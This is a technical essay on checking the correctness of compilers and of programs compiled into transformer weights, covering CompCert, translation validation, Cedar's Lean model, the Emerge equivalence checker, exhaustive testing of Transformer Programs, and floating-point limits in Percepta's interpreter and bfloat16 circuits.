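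The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's optimisation stages, although they found some in those of every other compiler they tested. After about six CPU-years of testing, they had also found no wrong-code errors in the version under development in early 2011. In a transformer compiler with a similar proof, the places to look for bugs would be the code that reads the program and encodes its inputs, and the formal definition of the hardware's arithmetic.

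### A proof for each output

Proving a whole compiler correct takes years, and later changes to the compiler can break the proof. In 1998, Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, which checks each output instead. After every compilation, a separate tool, the validator, tries to prove that the output means the same as the source, and rejects the output if it can't.

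Suppose a C program halves a 32-bit whole number, and the compiler replaces the division with a faster instruction that shifts all the bits one place to the right. The two agree on every number from 0 upwards, but −1 divided by 2 is 0 in C, while the shift gives −1. A validator can use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas with arithmetic can be satisfied, to check whether any 32-bit number gives different results. The solver will return an odd negative number as a counterexample. If the compiler instead adds 1 to negative numbers before shifting, the solver proves the translation correct for all 4.3 billion inputs.

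A wrong output would fail the check however it was produced, even if the compiler were full of bugs or a language model had guessed the code. Users only have to trust the validator, its solver and the formal definitions of both languages. Some validators are simple enough to prove correct. CompCert contains one for register allocation, the choice of which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots. The routine that assigns the slots is unproved, but the validator rejects any bad assignment.

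The disadvantage is that every output needs its own proof, and a validator may reject correct code because it can't find one. Compiled transformers suit this method in one respect, since they perform a fixed sequence of operations for an input of a given length, without the open-ended loops that make C programs hard to analyse. However, softmax uses exponentials, which most SMT solvers handle poorly. If the domain is small enough, comparing the network with its reference evaluator on every input is a simple form of translation validation.

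### Cedar's engine and its proved model

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for specifying who may do what in an application. Its engine allows a request if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it, and denies it otherwise. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes both the production engine, written in the programming language Rust, and a simple model of it written in Lean, a proof assistant that can also run programs. The parts implemented in both languages take about 1,700 lines in Lean and about 11,600 in Rust.

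The team proved that in the model, a forbid policy that applies always leads to a denial, and the order of the policies never affects the decision. They also proved that a policy that passes Cedar's policy checker never causes a type error, such as comparing two users by size. These proofs don't cover the Rust code, which the team compares with the model by differential testing on millions of randomly generated inputs.

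The main generator starts with a schema, which lists the types of users, resources and actions. It then generates data that fits the schema, and finally policies and requests that refer to that data. If the tool generated these independently, most policies would refer to users and attributes that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise error handling. A second generator allows type errors in the policies' conditions, so that the tests cover error handling too. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from the main generator were just the word "true" or "false". A count of passed tests is weaker evidence if a third of the tests had little chance of failing. The team added a generator of more varied expressions, for which the figure was 9.7%.

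| Method | Bugs found | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs in Lean | 4 | Policy checker |
| Differential testing of Rust against Lean | 10 | 6 in the authorization engine, 4 in the policy checker |
| Tests of general properties of the Rust code, for example that printing a policy and reading it back changes nothing | 11 | 6 in reading and printing policies, 2 in the formatter, 3 in the policy checker |

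Some of the mismatches came from errors in the Lean model, which, for example, wrongly rejected "::" in IP addresses. In another case, the two implementations measured string length in different units, and the team eventually dropped the feature because it confused users.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed. Six were in areas the tests didn't cover, such as malformed policies and functions that no test called. The generators failed to produce the inputs that would have triggered the other three. One of these was in the operation that decides whether a user belongs to a group, which is central to authorization. The team found another, an infinite loop in the policy checker, while proving that the model always terminates.

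Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, gives a smaller example of how the source of the test cases affects which defects testing finds. A prototype policy engine matched the published verdicts in all 42 cases that it could express from a library of rules for Kubernetes, a system for running server software. Differential testing against Cedar then exposed three defects. One was an assumption that requests are allowed by default, which would have inverted every authorization policy.

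### Does proof remove trust or move it?

Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, criticise Cedar because its tests only sample the link between the model and the engine. They instead generate policy-enforcement code from a specification and prove that it makes the specified decision for every policy, request and session their language can express. They acknowledge that neither approach eliminates trust and "both relocate it".

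Their own proof still depends on the code generator, the solver, the C compiler and a short hand-written routine that copies each request into a 75-byte block. If that routine put a field in the wrong place, the proved code would correctly decide a different request from the one it received. They also had to use a much more limited language. The deployed version has eight rules and no wildcards. The solver ran out of memory at about 24 gigabytes when they tried to prove a 32-rule version in one piece. Splitting the rules into groups of eight solved the memory problem but required additional unproved code to combine the answers.

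Disselkoen and colleagues explain why they don't deploy Cedar's Lean code. Few programmers know Lean, it lacks many libraries, and finding a fault could mean stepping through the C code that Lean generates. C also doesn't protect against memory errors, so a bug in Lean's compiler could create a security hole. Deploying the Lean version would therefore mean trusting that compiler instead of the tests. Speed doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because the Lean authorization code took a median of 6 microseconds in their tests, compared with 10 for the Rust code.

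This is a good defence of Cedar as an engineering decision, but the two kinds of trust still aren't equal. Every program that uses a C compiler is another chance to notice the compiler's bugs, whereas only the Cedar team's tests check this engine against this model. If the makers of a compiled transformer have only compared it with an interpreter, there is less reason to trust it than Cedar, unless somebody has also proved something about the interpreter.

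Individual Cedar policies can be checked by proof instead of tests. Cedar includes a tool that translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver, which can prove that two policies allow exactly the same requests. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses this tool to check policies written by an untrusted language model. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, first approves small statements of what the requirements mean. The system uses these to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. If a policy fails, the solver's counterexample goes back to the language model, which tries again.

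On 200 cases with an independent reference policy, the resulting policy was equivalent to the reference in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. The proof can't correct a misunderstood requirement. In one example, a musician's band members may download her album. If the statements record only that users are "band members", not which band they belong to, members of any band can download it and every later check still passes.

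### Checking two versions of a large model

Similar problems arise in the software that runs large language models. HuggingFace Transformers is a library of reference implementations, and vLLM is a faster system for serving models. Both can load the same trained weights, but they split the calculation into different operations and store some weight matrices in different layouts. They also use fused kernels, which are single routines that perform several steps.

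Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, built a tool called Emerge to check whether two such versions compute the same mathematical function. It works as follows:

1. It runs both versions on the same inputs and records their operations as two graphs.
2. It matches the inputs and weights by their values, allowing for differences in layout.
3. Wherever both graphs apply the same operation to matched inputs, it treats the results as equal.
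4. Among the remaining results, it looks for pairs whose values are close, by default within a tolerance of 0.01. Each pair is only a candidate for equality.
5. It turns each candidate into a general rule by replacing the particular inputs with variables.
6. It checks the rule with an SMT solver if possible and with random tests otherwise. If the rule passes, Emerge treats the two results as equal and can reuse the rule in later layers.

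One version of GPT-2, for instance, multiplies by a weight matrix and adds a constant with the operation `addmm`. The other uses `linear`, which expects the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Emerge derives the rule `linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c)` and tests it on random inputs. If such rules connect the final outputs, Emerge reports that the versions are equivalent. Otherwise it reports the earliest difference the rules don't cover.

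Only some of these steps are proofs.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Recording the graphs | A run on chosen inputs, which omits any branch those inputs don't take |
| Matching the weights | Comparison of stored values within a tolerance |
| Same operation on matched inputs | Logical deduction |
| Rules for simple arithmetic and for rearranging arrays | SMT proof, with real numbers in place of the computer's rounded ones |
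| Rules for fused attention, softmax and similar operations | Random tests |

Zhan and colleagues ran Emerge on correct implementations from five model families, and it reported all of them equivalent. Each model took between 11 seconds and about six minutes. The checks used 86 rules, counting repeats across models. The solver proved 64 of these, and the other 22 only passed random tests. The tested rules include those for attention, which all these models use, so each result presumably depends on at least one rule that was tested but not proved. The results are therefore stronger evidence than an ordinary comparison of outputs, but they do not prove equivalence.

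Matching weights by value could be a problem for compiled transformers. With a relative tolerance of 0.01, a weight of 100 would match one of 99.5. This may not matter when both versions load the same file. But a tool for checking a compiler's weights should compare them exactly, because small changes to single weights can break a network in ways that random tests don't detect.

Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs, while TTrace, a tool that compares intermediate values within calculated tolerances, detected 7. Two of the three bugs Emerge missed depended on branches that the inputs never triggered, and the third depended on how the software loaded the weights, which the graphs don't show. Emerge also found eight new problems that developers confirmed. In GPT-2, both libraries ignored a setting for scaling attention scores when users chose certain faster attention routines. vLLM's version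 of Qwen1 lacked a correction to attention for long inputs. This affected results only when the input was longer than the model's basic limit.

### Close outputs on a few inputs

Developers often accept a new implementation of a model because its outputs are close enough to the old ones on some sample inputs. They usually can't require identical outputs, because the two versions round differently and the differences can build up from layer to layer. But a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding may also hide a small bug. Short prompts would not reveal the missing correction in Qwen1 at any tolerance.

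Close scores don't guarantee the same answer either. If each of the new version's scores differs from the old one by at most ε, the gap between the two highest scores can shrink by up to 2ε. The top answer can therefore change if the gap was less than 2ε, but not if it was larger. Compiled networks often have a clear top answer, so a match within a small tolerance is fairly convincing evidence that both versions agree on the input tested, but it doesn't show that they agree on inputs nobody ran.

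Emerge also uses a tolerance, but except when it is matching weights, a close match only suggests a rule, which still has to pass a proof or further tests on new inputs. The tool wastes time on false candidates if the tolerance is too wide, and may fail to connect two equivalent versions if it is too narrow.

Even when a translation matches the original program in every test, it may differ on other inputs. *ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied language models translating scientific programs from Fortran to Python. The models often replaced ANINT, Fortran's function for rounding to a whole number, with a similar Python function. Both functions round 1.5 and 2.25 to 2, but ANINT rounds 2.5 to 3, while the Python function rounds it to 2 because it rounds ties to the nearest even number. In a widely used materials-modelling program, this difference changed all three components of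 one result from −4 to 4.

ForTress stores translations as reusable rules and tries to prove them correct in Lean. The translated programs matched the originals bit for bit in every test. Of 188 formal checks on the rules, 121 ended in a proof of correctness, some under extra conditions. Lean confirmed a proof that the original translation rule for rounding was wrong, and later a proof that the core of a repaired version was correct.

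The second proof, however, treats the program's rounded numbers as real numbers. Dai and colleagues mention another incorrect translation, which rounds to the nearest integer by adding 0.5 and rounding down. This is correct for positive real numbers, but for the largest 64-bit floating-point number below 0.5, the computer rounds the sum up to 1, so the program returns 1 instead of 0. A proof over the real numbers would not detect this error. The same gap affects the arithmetic rules that Emerge proves, and it would affect any proof that ignores rounding in a compiled transformer.

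### Which of these exists for transformer compilers

As of October 2026, no compiler from programs to transformer weights appears to have a machine-checked proof like CompCert's. The nearest results are proofs on paper, such as the theorem on how far to scale up attention scores. They cover a mathematical construction rather than a compiler's code.

Tracr's and ALTA's developers rely mainly on testing compiled networks against an interpreter, much as the Cedar team tests Rust against Lean, but nobody appears to have proved anything about the Tracr or ALTA interpreter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closest to translation validation. They don't trust the language model that writes their networks, and they try to prove each network correct on a stated domain.

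RASP's developers could realistically follow Cedar's example next. The language has few operations, so a Lean version of its interpreter should be fairly short. They could prove properties of that version and then test compiled networks against it. Proving the compiler correct would be harder, because the proof would need a formal definition of the network as it actually runs, including how the hardware rounds and the order in which it adds. If the definition omitted such a detail, the theorem might not hold for the real network. CompCert had this problem with its PowerPC instructions, but the assembler rejected the result, and a transformer has no assembler to do that.

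## A counting program that passed every sampled test

Lee and colleagues trained a small transformer on histogram, the same task as the counting program that Tracr compiles. At each position, it should output how often the symbol there occurs in the input, so 1, 5, 1, 2 should give 2, 1, 2, 1. The network got every sequence in its sampled test set right. But given seven copies of the symbol 4, it outputs six at every position instead of seven, even though its training data could include inputs of that length and with that symbol.

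This network learned its weights from examples, so it is not a compiled transformer. Its failure is still relevant to compiled ones because the trained network has similar parts, including named variables, attention that follows yes-or-no rules, and lookup tables. The task also has an obvious reference evaluator and few enough possible inputs to test them all, which makes it possible to count exactly how many errors a sample could have missed. A compiler can make a very similar mistake, though for a different reason, since it doesn't learn from examples.

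### Transformers that can be turned into Python

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed this kind of network, which they call a Transformer Program. To go in the opposite direction from Tracr, they restricted a transformer during training so that its weights could be translated into readable Python.

Like a Tracr network, a Transformer Program keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream. Each attention head has a table that pairs each value at the current position with a value to look for elsewhere. The head either copies the value at the nearest match or adds up the values at all the matches. A classifier then scores each possible answer by summing learned weights, and the program outputs the answer with the highest score.

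Training makes small adjustments, which don't suit all-or-nothing choices such as which variable a head should read, so each head starts by reading a blend of the candidates. A setting called the temperature controls the blend, and training lowers it from 3.0 to 0.01. By the end, one candidate usually has nearly all the weight. Extraction then keeps only the top candidate for each choice and writes the result as Python.

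Friedman and colleagues reported 100% accuracy on the histogram task. In *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues repeated the experiments, reached 100% with the smallest network they tried, and concluded that the task seems especially easy to learn. Both groups measured accuracy on sampled inputs.

### Why seven copies of 4 give six

The extracted Python shows where the error occurs. For a 4, one head selects every position that contains a 4 and adds one for each, so it correctly gets seven. But the classifier's table of weights only has columns for the answers one to six, so the program picks the best of these, which is six.

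The columns come from the answers in the training data, where no example needed a seven. This was the most likely outcome. Of the 279,936 strings of seven symbols from an alphabet of six, only the six that repeat one symbol throughout need the answer seven, or one in 46,656. For another task with the same inputs, a request for 20,000 examples left 16,200 for training. Even if all 16,200 had seven symbols and were drawn uniformly, there would be a 71% chance that none needed a seven. For 2,000 test inputs, the chance is 96%. A test set drawn in the same way as the training data will tend to lack the same rare inputs, so it is poor at finding faults caused by gaps in that data.

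The ALTA counting program has much the same fault if its programmer lists too few counts.

A reader could find the missing label without running the program, by comparing the list of answers with the largest possible count. But long programs are harder to check by reading. Oosterlaar's group struggled to follow a 300-line sorting program, and the two frequency-ranking programs that Lee and colleagues examined each have more than 2,000 lines.

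### Asking Z3 for a counterexample

Lee's group found the failure with an existing tool that uses Z3, a widely used SMT solver. The tool translates the network, with its choices made discrete, into logical formulas. For inputs of seven symbols, the formulas contain seven unknowns, each between 0 and 5, and define the counts, table lookups, scores and final answers in terms of them. A last formula states that at least one answer is wrong. If Z3 finds values that satisfy all the formulas, those values are a possible counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, the network is right on every input of that length, provided the formulas describe it correctly.

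The researchers check each possible counterexample by running the extracted Python on it, and accept it only if the answer is wrong. If the answer is right, the formulas and the program disagree, so the tool excludes that input and searches again, up to twenty times. This kind of check is common in software verification. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a standard format for verification tasks, requires counterexamples to contain enough detail for a user to run them. *IRONPROOF* (2026), which checks translations from the programming language COBOL into Python, also doesn't report every counterexample as an error. For two programs, Z3 found counterexamples with input values that had no declared range, and the programs might never receive such values.

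No single run can confirm that there are no counterexamples, so this result depends much more on the formulas, which may leave out part of the program. For example, *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) translates Python rules for controlling a system into Z3 formulas that cover arithmetic and branches, but leaves exceptions and array indexing to tests.

The statement that Z3 checks may also be too weak. In frequency ranking, the network must list the distinct symbols from most to least frequent, with ties in order of first occurrence. The formula for this task didn't check the order of ties, so a program that always got ties wrong could still pass. Rounding the weights to two decimal places in translation could also have changed the winner on one input, where the two highest scores in a frequency ranking program were 13.7710 and 13.7663.

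The number of programs proved correct can also mislead. *IRONPROOF* proved 606 translated programs equivalent to their originals, but 540 of these take no input, so each of those proofs covers only one computation.

Z3 can also be slower than testing every input. In the double histogram task, the network counts how many distinct symbols occur as often as the current one. Z3 took about 100 minutes to check all inputs of six symbols, and it had not finished checking inputs of seven symbols after eight hours. The researchers instead ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs of seven symbols and found no errors.

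### Running every input

The complete histogram domain contains all strings of one to seven symbols from an alphabet of six:

6 + 6² + 6³ + 6⁴ + 6⁵ + 6⁶ + 6⁷ = 335,922.

Lee and colleagues ran a second histogram network on all of the inputs. It had the same configuration as the first but came from a separate training run. It answered 42 of the inputs incorrectly.

| Highest count in the input | Inputs | Wrong |
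|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 335,700 | 0 |
| 6 | 216 | 36 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 |

The missing label explains only the bottom row. The network could output six, yet it still failed on 36 of the 216 inputs that contain a symbol six times, likely because its training data contained very few of them. Even if all 16,200 training examples had seven symbols, only about 12 would be expected to have a highest count of six. Adding the missing label could therefore have left most of the errors in place.

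The 42 errors make up about one input in 8,000. If a tester draws inputs uniformly from the domain, the chance of missing all 42 is about 78% for 2,000 tests and 8% for 20,000. These figures don't apply to the researchers' own test set, because their generator didn't make every input in the domain equally likely.

If 2,000 uniform tests all passed, the bound for tests without failures would still allow about 500 wrong inputs at 95% confidence, so that result would be compatible with these 42. If the only errors were the six inputs whose correct answer is seven, even 20,000 uniform tests would miss them all 70% of the time. A tester who deliberately tried seven copies of any one symbol would find the missing label immediately.

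### Retraining on high counts

To repair the program, Lee's group changed the training data. The generator now built inputs with high counts 45% of the time, and 60% of those repeated a single symbol throughout. They retrained the whole network five times from different random starting points. With their choices made discrete, all five networks were right on all 335,922 inputs in the domain, which proves equivalence there without the need for a confidence level.

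The result applies to the networks, not to the Python extracted from them. Friedman's group describe the two as functionally identical, but Lee's group don't assume that the two always give the same answers. Anyone using the Python would need to run it on the whole domain as well, which would take little compute.

For seven copies of 4, one of the retrained programs now outputs seven. It counts seven at each position and also adds these counts together to get 49. The count of seven favours the answer six, while the 49 favours seven. With all the other contributions included, seven has the higher score, 67.8 to 54.4. There is little reason to expect such a balance of learned weights to give the right answer outside the checked range.

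The retrained program is certain to fail on some longer inputs. It has no label for eight, so it cannot give the right answer for an input of eight copies of one symbol. It probably can't even accept that input, because its position variable has only eight values, and the start marker and seven symbols use them all.

Oosterlaar and colleagues tested histogram networks on inputs up to ten symbols longer than any in training. Accuracy was close to training accuracy, but not perfect. Random long strings rarely consist almost entirely of one symbol, so these scores are weak evidence about how the networks handle very high counts. Proving correctness at every length requires other methods, such as those that *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) develops for a related language.

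The same kind of repair worked much less well for sorting. The first sorting program also had a perfect sampled score, but it turned six 3s into 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Before the repair, five sorting networks failed on an average of 11 of the 19,530 inputs in their domain. Training on more inputs with high counts fixed every failure on inputs that repeat one symbol six times, but the average number of failures rose to 48. A tester who only retried the known counterexamples would have thought the repair had worked.

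After about 30 retraining runs, Lee and colleagues had one sorting network that an exhaustive check found correct on all 19,530 inputs in the domain. Choosing the best of 30 networks by their scores on a sample would inflate the winner's score, because that network may have been lucky with the sample. An exhaustive check doesn't have this problem. However, the training method can't be relied on to produce another correct network.

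### Correct symbols and correct answers

Friedman's group measured token accuracy, the share of output positions that are right. Lee's group also measured sequence accuracy, which counts an answer as right only if every scored position is right. The two scores can differ greatly, as they did for the group's best networks before the changes to training.

| Task | Token accuracy (%) | Sequence accuracy (%) |
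|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Addition with letters marking the digits | 91.52 | 39.66 |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 |

The addition network adds numbers of one or two digits and gets fewer than 3% of its answers entirely right. Its token accuracy is much higher, partly because filler symbols count towards the score. The network produces one output for each input position, and for 19 + 22, five of these outputs are scored. The answer, 41, takes up two of them, and the other three should be filler. A network that gets both digits wrong but the filler right would therefore have a token accuracy of 60% on this sum.

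For the same reason, anyone comparing a compiled transformer with its reference evaluator should count an output as correct only if all of it matches. But sequence accuracy can still miss errors on inputs that weren't sampled. The first histogram and sorting programs scored 100% on it and were wrong on some other inputs.

### What extraction can lose

Turning a trained network into a program can also change its answers. In the earlier addition experiment, extracting a Python program after 71 rounds of training cut the share of correct answers from 90.50% to 14.16%. Stricter scoring does not explain the drop, because the Python score ignored the filler symbols, which should have made a high score easier to get.

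This probably happened because later layers had learned to work with the blends. Suppose a head takes 60% of its value from one variable and 40% from another. Extraction makes it read only the first, so the later layers receive a value that never occurred in training.

Continuing to train until the choices are almost discrete avoids such a sudden change, but accuracy can still fall. The same addition run ended at 56.12% after 500 rounds. On double histogram, five networks all exceeded 99.89% while their choices were soft. One of the final programs kept a perfect score, and the other four ended between 32.01% and 96.90%.

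## Interpreters and processors built into transformer weights

Lee and colleagues could check their histogram networks completely by running all 335,922 inputs. Such exhaustive testing is impossible when the input is itself a program. Several developers have built an interpreter or a processor into a transformer's weights, so that one fixed network should run any program it receives. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) describes a transformer that runs compiled C programs of up to 928 instructions. Each instruction takes 30 bits, so the program memory can be filled in more than 10^8,380 ways. Most of these are nonsense, but the useful programs are still far too numerous to test.

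The 3/n bound doesn't help either, because developers mostly choose test programs by hand. Trust in these machines therefore depends mainly on an argument about how they work, and that argument must hold for the arithmetic the hardware uses.

### Percepta's WebAssembly interpreter

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, March 2026) announced that the company Percepta had built an interpreter for WebAssembly into a transformer. WebAssembly is a low-level instruction set, and existing compilers can translate C into it. The transformer has seven layers with 18 attention heads each. It takes a program as tokens and writes a trace of the program's execution, using at most five tokens per instruction. To add 3 and 5, it writes 3, 5, their sum (8), the output and a halt.

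The trace also serves as the machine's memory. A transformer can't change earlier tokens, so it stores a value by adding a record to the trace. To read an address, it has to find the latest record for that address.

Tzamos claims that "if the compiled solver is correct, the transformer's execution is correct as well". He supports this with an explanation of the construction and a demonstration. A compiled Sudoku solver solved every puzzle in the benchmarks he used, and it finished one famously hard puzzle in under three minutes, or roughly five million tokens at the stated speed. One misread address could easily ruin a run of that length, so the result is real evidence for his claim. But checking the final grid against the rules of Sudoku doesn't confirm the steps that produced it. A solver that tries digits and backtracks could recover from a wrong step, and the demonstration doesn't test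 instructions that the solver never uses.

The announcement included neither the full code nor the weights, but Percepta has since published a repository, transformer-vm, under an open-source licence. *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm* is another developer's version for a different machine-learning framework, and its documentation includes a comparison with the original on four example programs. Agreement on these programs would show that the port follows Percepta's code, but not that either follows the WebAssembly standard.

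*Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, a post on austegard.com, describes an independent rebuild made before its makers had access to Percepta's code. An AI system, directed by a software architect, worked from Percepta's announcement for a day and a half and produced a transformer with 12 instructions. Its traces matched those of a reference interpreter token for token on every test program, including Fibonacci numbers and multiplication by repeated addition. The post concludes that Percepta's core claim is valid. The rebuild shows that the method can work, but it can't show whether Percepta's own weights contain a mistake.

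A later version, documented in oaustegard's *llm-as-computer*, has 55 instructions. Its integration tests compare two implementations of the transformer, one written with the numerical library NumPy and the other with PyTorch. These tests can't reveal a mistake that both implementations share.

### Looking up a memory address

Percepta's attention heads use keys and queries of only two numbers each, which lets the software find the best match without scanning the whole trace. A record for address j has the key (2j, −j²). To read address q, the head uses the query (q, 1). The score is the sum of the two products:

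2jq − j² = q² − (q − j)².

The right address, j = q, scores q². The addresses next to it score q² − 1, and all the others score less, so the right address wins by 1. (A plain-text copy of Tzamos's post prints the key as (2j, j²). With that key the largest address would always win, so the minus sign must be missing by mistake.)

This margin can disappear when the computer rounds. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24, which is 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. The square of 4,096 is exactly 2^24. Suppose that a program reads address 4,096 and the memory also holds a value at 4,097. The square of 4,097 is 16,785,409, which the computer rounds to 16,785,408. The score of address 4,097 is then

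33,562,624 − 16,785,408 = 16,777,216,

the same as the score of the right address. Percepta's heads average the values when scores tie. If the two addresses hold 10 and 20, the program reads 15.

Scaling up the scores, as Tracr does, doesn't help here because two equal scores stay equal. Doing the addition in a wider number format doesn't help either, because the stored key already contains the error.

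| Number format | Every whole number is exact up to | Neighbouring addresses first tie at |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 256 | 16 |
| 16-bit half precision | 2,048 | 46 |
| 32-bit | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| 64-bit | about 9 × 10^15 | about 95 million |

The fault would never appear in a program that only uses low addresses. Tzamos doesn't mention rounding or an address limit when describing the lookup, and the PyTorch code in the post would use 32-bit numbers by default. The published software may handle this differently, but anyone who runs programs with a larger memory on it should test addresses around 4,096 directly. The rebuild uses the same kind of key, and austegard.com reports lookups among 50,000 entries, which would need 64-bit numbers if each entry had its own address. NumPy defaults to 64-bit numbers and PyTorch to 32-bit, so the two implementations could give different results on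 large memories unless the developers set the format themselves.

Splitting each address into two 11-bit halves, with a separate pair of numbers for each half, would keep about four million addresses exact in 32-bit arithmetic. But each key would then have four numbers, and Percepta's fast search depends on keys having two.

Turkcan's *Loom* avoids squares by writing each address as a list of +1s and −1s, one for each binary digit. The score is the number of digits that match the requested address minus the number that differ. With ten digits, the right address scores 10 and every other address scores 8 or less. Even bfloat16 represents these numbers exactly, and doubling the memory raises the highest score by only 1.

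Percepta's design must also handle repeated writes. Two records for the same address have the same key, so averaging them would mix the old and new values. A small bonus for later records would break the tie, but all the bonuses must fit within the margin of 1. Near address 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit scores are 1/16 apart, so there is room for fewer than 16 different bonuses. Having the search software keep only the latest record for each address would be safer.

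### A processor inside Qwen3.5-4B

Divyansh Agrawal's Qwenputer extends Alibaba's language model Qwen3.5-4B with layers that act as a 32-bit RISC-V processor. RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions. His QwenPU adds a vector unit, which applies one instruction to several numbers at once. Another developer has built a processor with parallel lanes and a file system into Qwen models.

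*LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) builds on Agrawal's compiler and describes what his processor, QwenPU, can run. QwenPU runs stories260K, a language model with 260,000 weights that writes children's stories, as an ordinary C program. Each token of the large model advances the processor only a little, so one character of the story takes about 25,000 tokens.

A story of 300 characters would take about 7.5 million tokens. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of introducing an error, an error-free run would have a chance of about 1 in 1,800. A long run that matches a reference is therefore good evidence that the operations in that run are reliable. However, the program repeats the same few operations on similar data, so the run is weaker evidence than 7.5 million independent tests would be. The run also would not reveal a fault in an instruction that the story program never uses.

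Chawla and Dhiman report the resources QwenPU needs to run, but not which programs Agrawal used to compare it with a reference processor or how it looks up memory. Agrawal's code is on GitHub and his compiler is open source, so others can test QwenPU against an ordinary RISC-V simulator.

A test of QwenPU's correctness would need to run the same version of the story model on QwenPU and on the reference evaluator. QwenPU runs a version with 4-bit weights, whereas the original stories260K has 32-bit weights, so even a processor that made no errors could produce different stories from the original.

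### Keeping every sum within bfloat16

To avoid using thousands of tokens per character, Chawla and Dhiman compile a story generator's calculations into 40 layers instead of running the generator as a program. They place these layers in front of Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the combined model writes one character per token. The generator predicts text less well than stories260K, at 1.145 bits per character on held-out stories compared with 0.894.

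Qwen calculates in bfloat16, which represents every whole number from −256 to 256 but rounds 257 to 256. Sums in an ordinary neural network easily exceed this range. Chawla and Dhiman therefore restrict the generator during training. Each hidden unit adds up whole numbers to get a sum z, then outputs 1 if z reaches a threshold θ and 0 if it doesn't. With relu(a) equal to a for positive a and 0 otherwise, two units in the larger model can reproduce this decision:

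[z ≥ θ] = relu(z − θ + 1) − relu(z − θ).

If z is five above the threshold, the result is 6 − 5 = 1. If z is below the threshold, both terms are 0. But if z is 256 above the threshold, the first term should be 257 but gets rounded to 256, so the result is 256 − 256 = 0 and the unit is off when it should be on.

The compiler can rule this out if z always lies between ℓ and u and the span u − ℓ is at most 511. The largest value in the formula is u − θ + 1. A mirrored formula tests for z < θ, and its largest value is θ − ℓ. These two values add up to u − ℓ + 1, which is at most 512, so at least one of them is no more than 256, and the compiler can use that formula and stay within the exact range.

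| Part of the generator | What it calculates | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Sum of 24 table entries, each from −7 to 7 | Span of 336 |
| Layers 2 and 3 | Sum of up to 500 inputs of 0 or 1, each with weight 1 or −1 | Span of 500 |
| Choice of character | Difference between two scores, each from −128 to 128 | Between −256 and 256 |

These limits hold for every possible story because they follow from the permitted weights and the number of inputs. The compiler also splits long sums so that no partial sum leaves the exact range. If the values entering a layer are exact, every threshold decision and every comparison between two characters' scores is correct.

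A proof for the whole network would have to cover more than these sums. The generator also has eight memory tables that record the character that followed a similar passage earlier in the story. Each table has 2,048 slots, and the compiled version gives each slot its own direction, so the lookup doesn't use squares. The proof would still have to show that the memory keeps its contents exactly, that the larger model's rescaling between layers doesn't disturb the whole numbers, and that the final layer selects the right token.

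Chawla and Dhiman rely on tests for these parts. They export the trained generator as a whole-number program, which serves as the reference evaluator. The compiled circuit matched it when they rounded every intermediate result to bfloat16. The combined model also produced the same characters "in the tested runs", which were 300 characters long and some of which followed ordinary conversation. The outputs can be compared this way because the generator takes its variety from a fixed table that repeats every 128 characters, so the same opening always leads to the same story. Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that these checks don't verify every sequence.

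Agreement with the reference also doesn't make the whole chatbot reliable. Qwen controls when the story generator starts, and it got this wrong for four of 60 test messages, including a request about the history of the Eiffel Tower.

*A CPU Inside an LLM* compiles arithmetic on numbers of up to six digits into Qwen3.5-4B and IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, but the arithmetic is reliable only for sums within a certain range. To multiply, the network adds up digit products in columns and decides how many tens to carry by comparing each total with 9.5, 19.5 and so on. An error smaller than 0.5 can't change the carry. For totals up to 81, the paper bounds the error below 0.15 in 32-bit arithmetic, but its bound for bfloat16 is 1.43, which is too large to rule out a wrong carry.

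One bfloat16 version of Granite made a carry error on 5 of 1,200 test problems. For example, it computed −348 × 29 as −9082 instead of −10092. All five results were correct in 32-bit arithmetic.

### Checking answers as they appear

While the compiled generator writes a story, Chawla and Dhiman compare each character with the output of the whole-number reference program. A check at run time covers the inputs users provide, so it doesn't matter whether earlier tests resembled them. If the two characters differ, the system can stop or use the reference program's character.

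Checking every output against the reference evaluator requires running the reference each time, and once it has produced the right character, there is little need for the network's copy. This check makes sense during development or a trial period, when the aim is to find mismatches. Permanent checking makes more sense for problems whose answers take much less work to check than to find, such as Sudoku.

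Casting out nines is a quick partial check on multiplication. It uses each number's remainder after division by nine, which you find by adding the digits until one remains, counting 9 as 0. For 348 × 29, the factors reduce to 6 and 2. Their product, 12, reduces to 3, as does the correct answer, 10092, but the wrong answer 9082 reduces to 1. The check would have caught all five of Granite's carry errors. Passing it doesn't prove an answer is right, because an answer off by a multiple of nine also passes.

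### From one step to every program

A proof can cover all programs without listing them. The machine's state consists of its program, memory and current position. One must prove that the network starts with a correct encoding of the state and that, from the encoding of any valid state, one step produces exactly the encoding of the state the reference interpreter would reach next. By induction, the network is then correct after any number of steps. Because the program is part of the state, the result covers every program that fits in the machine. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the same kind of induction for their shortest-path networks.

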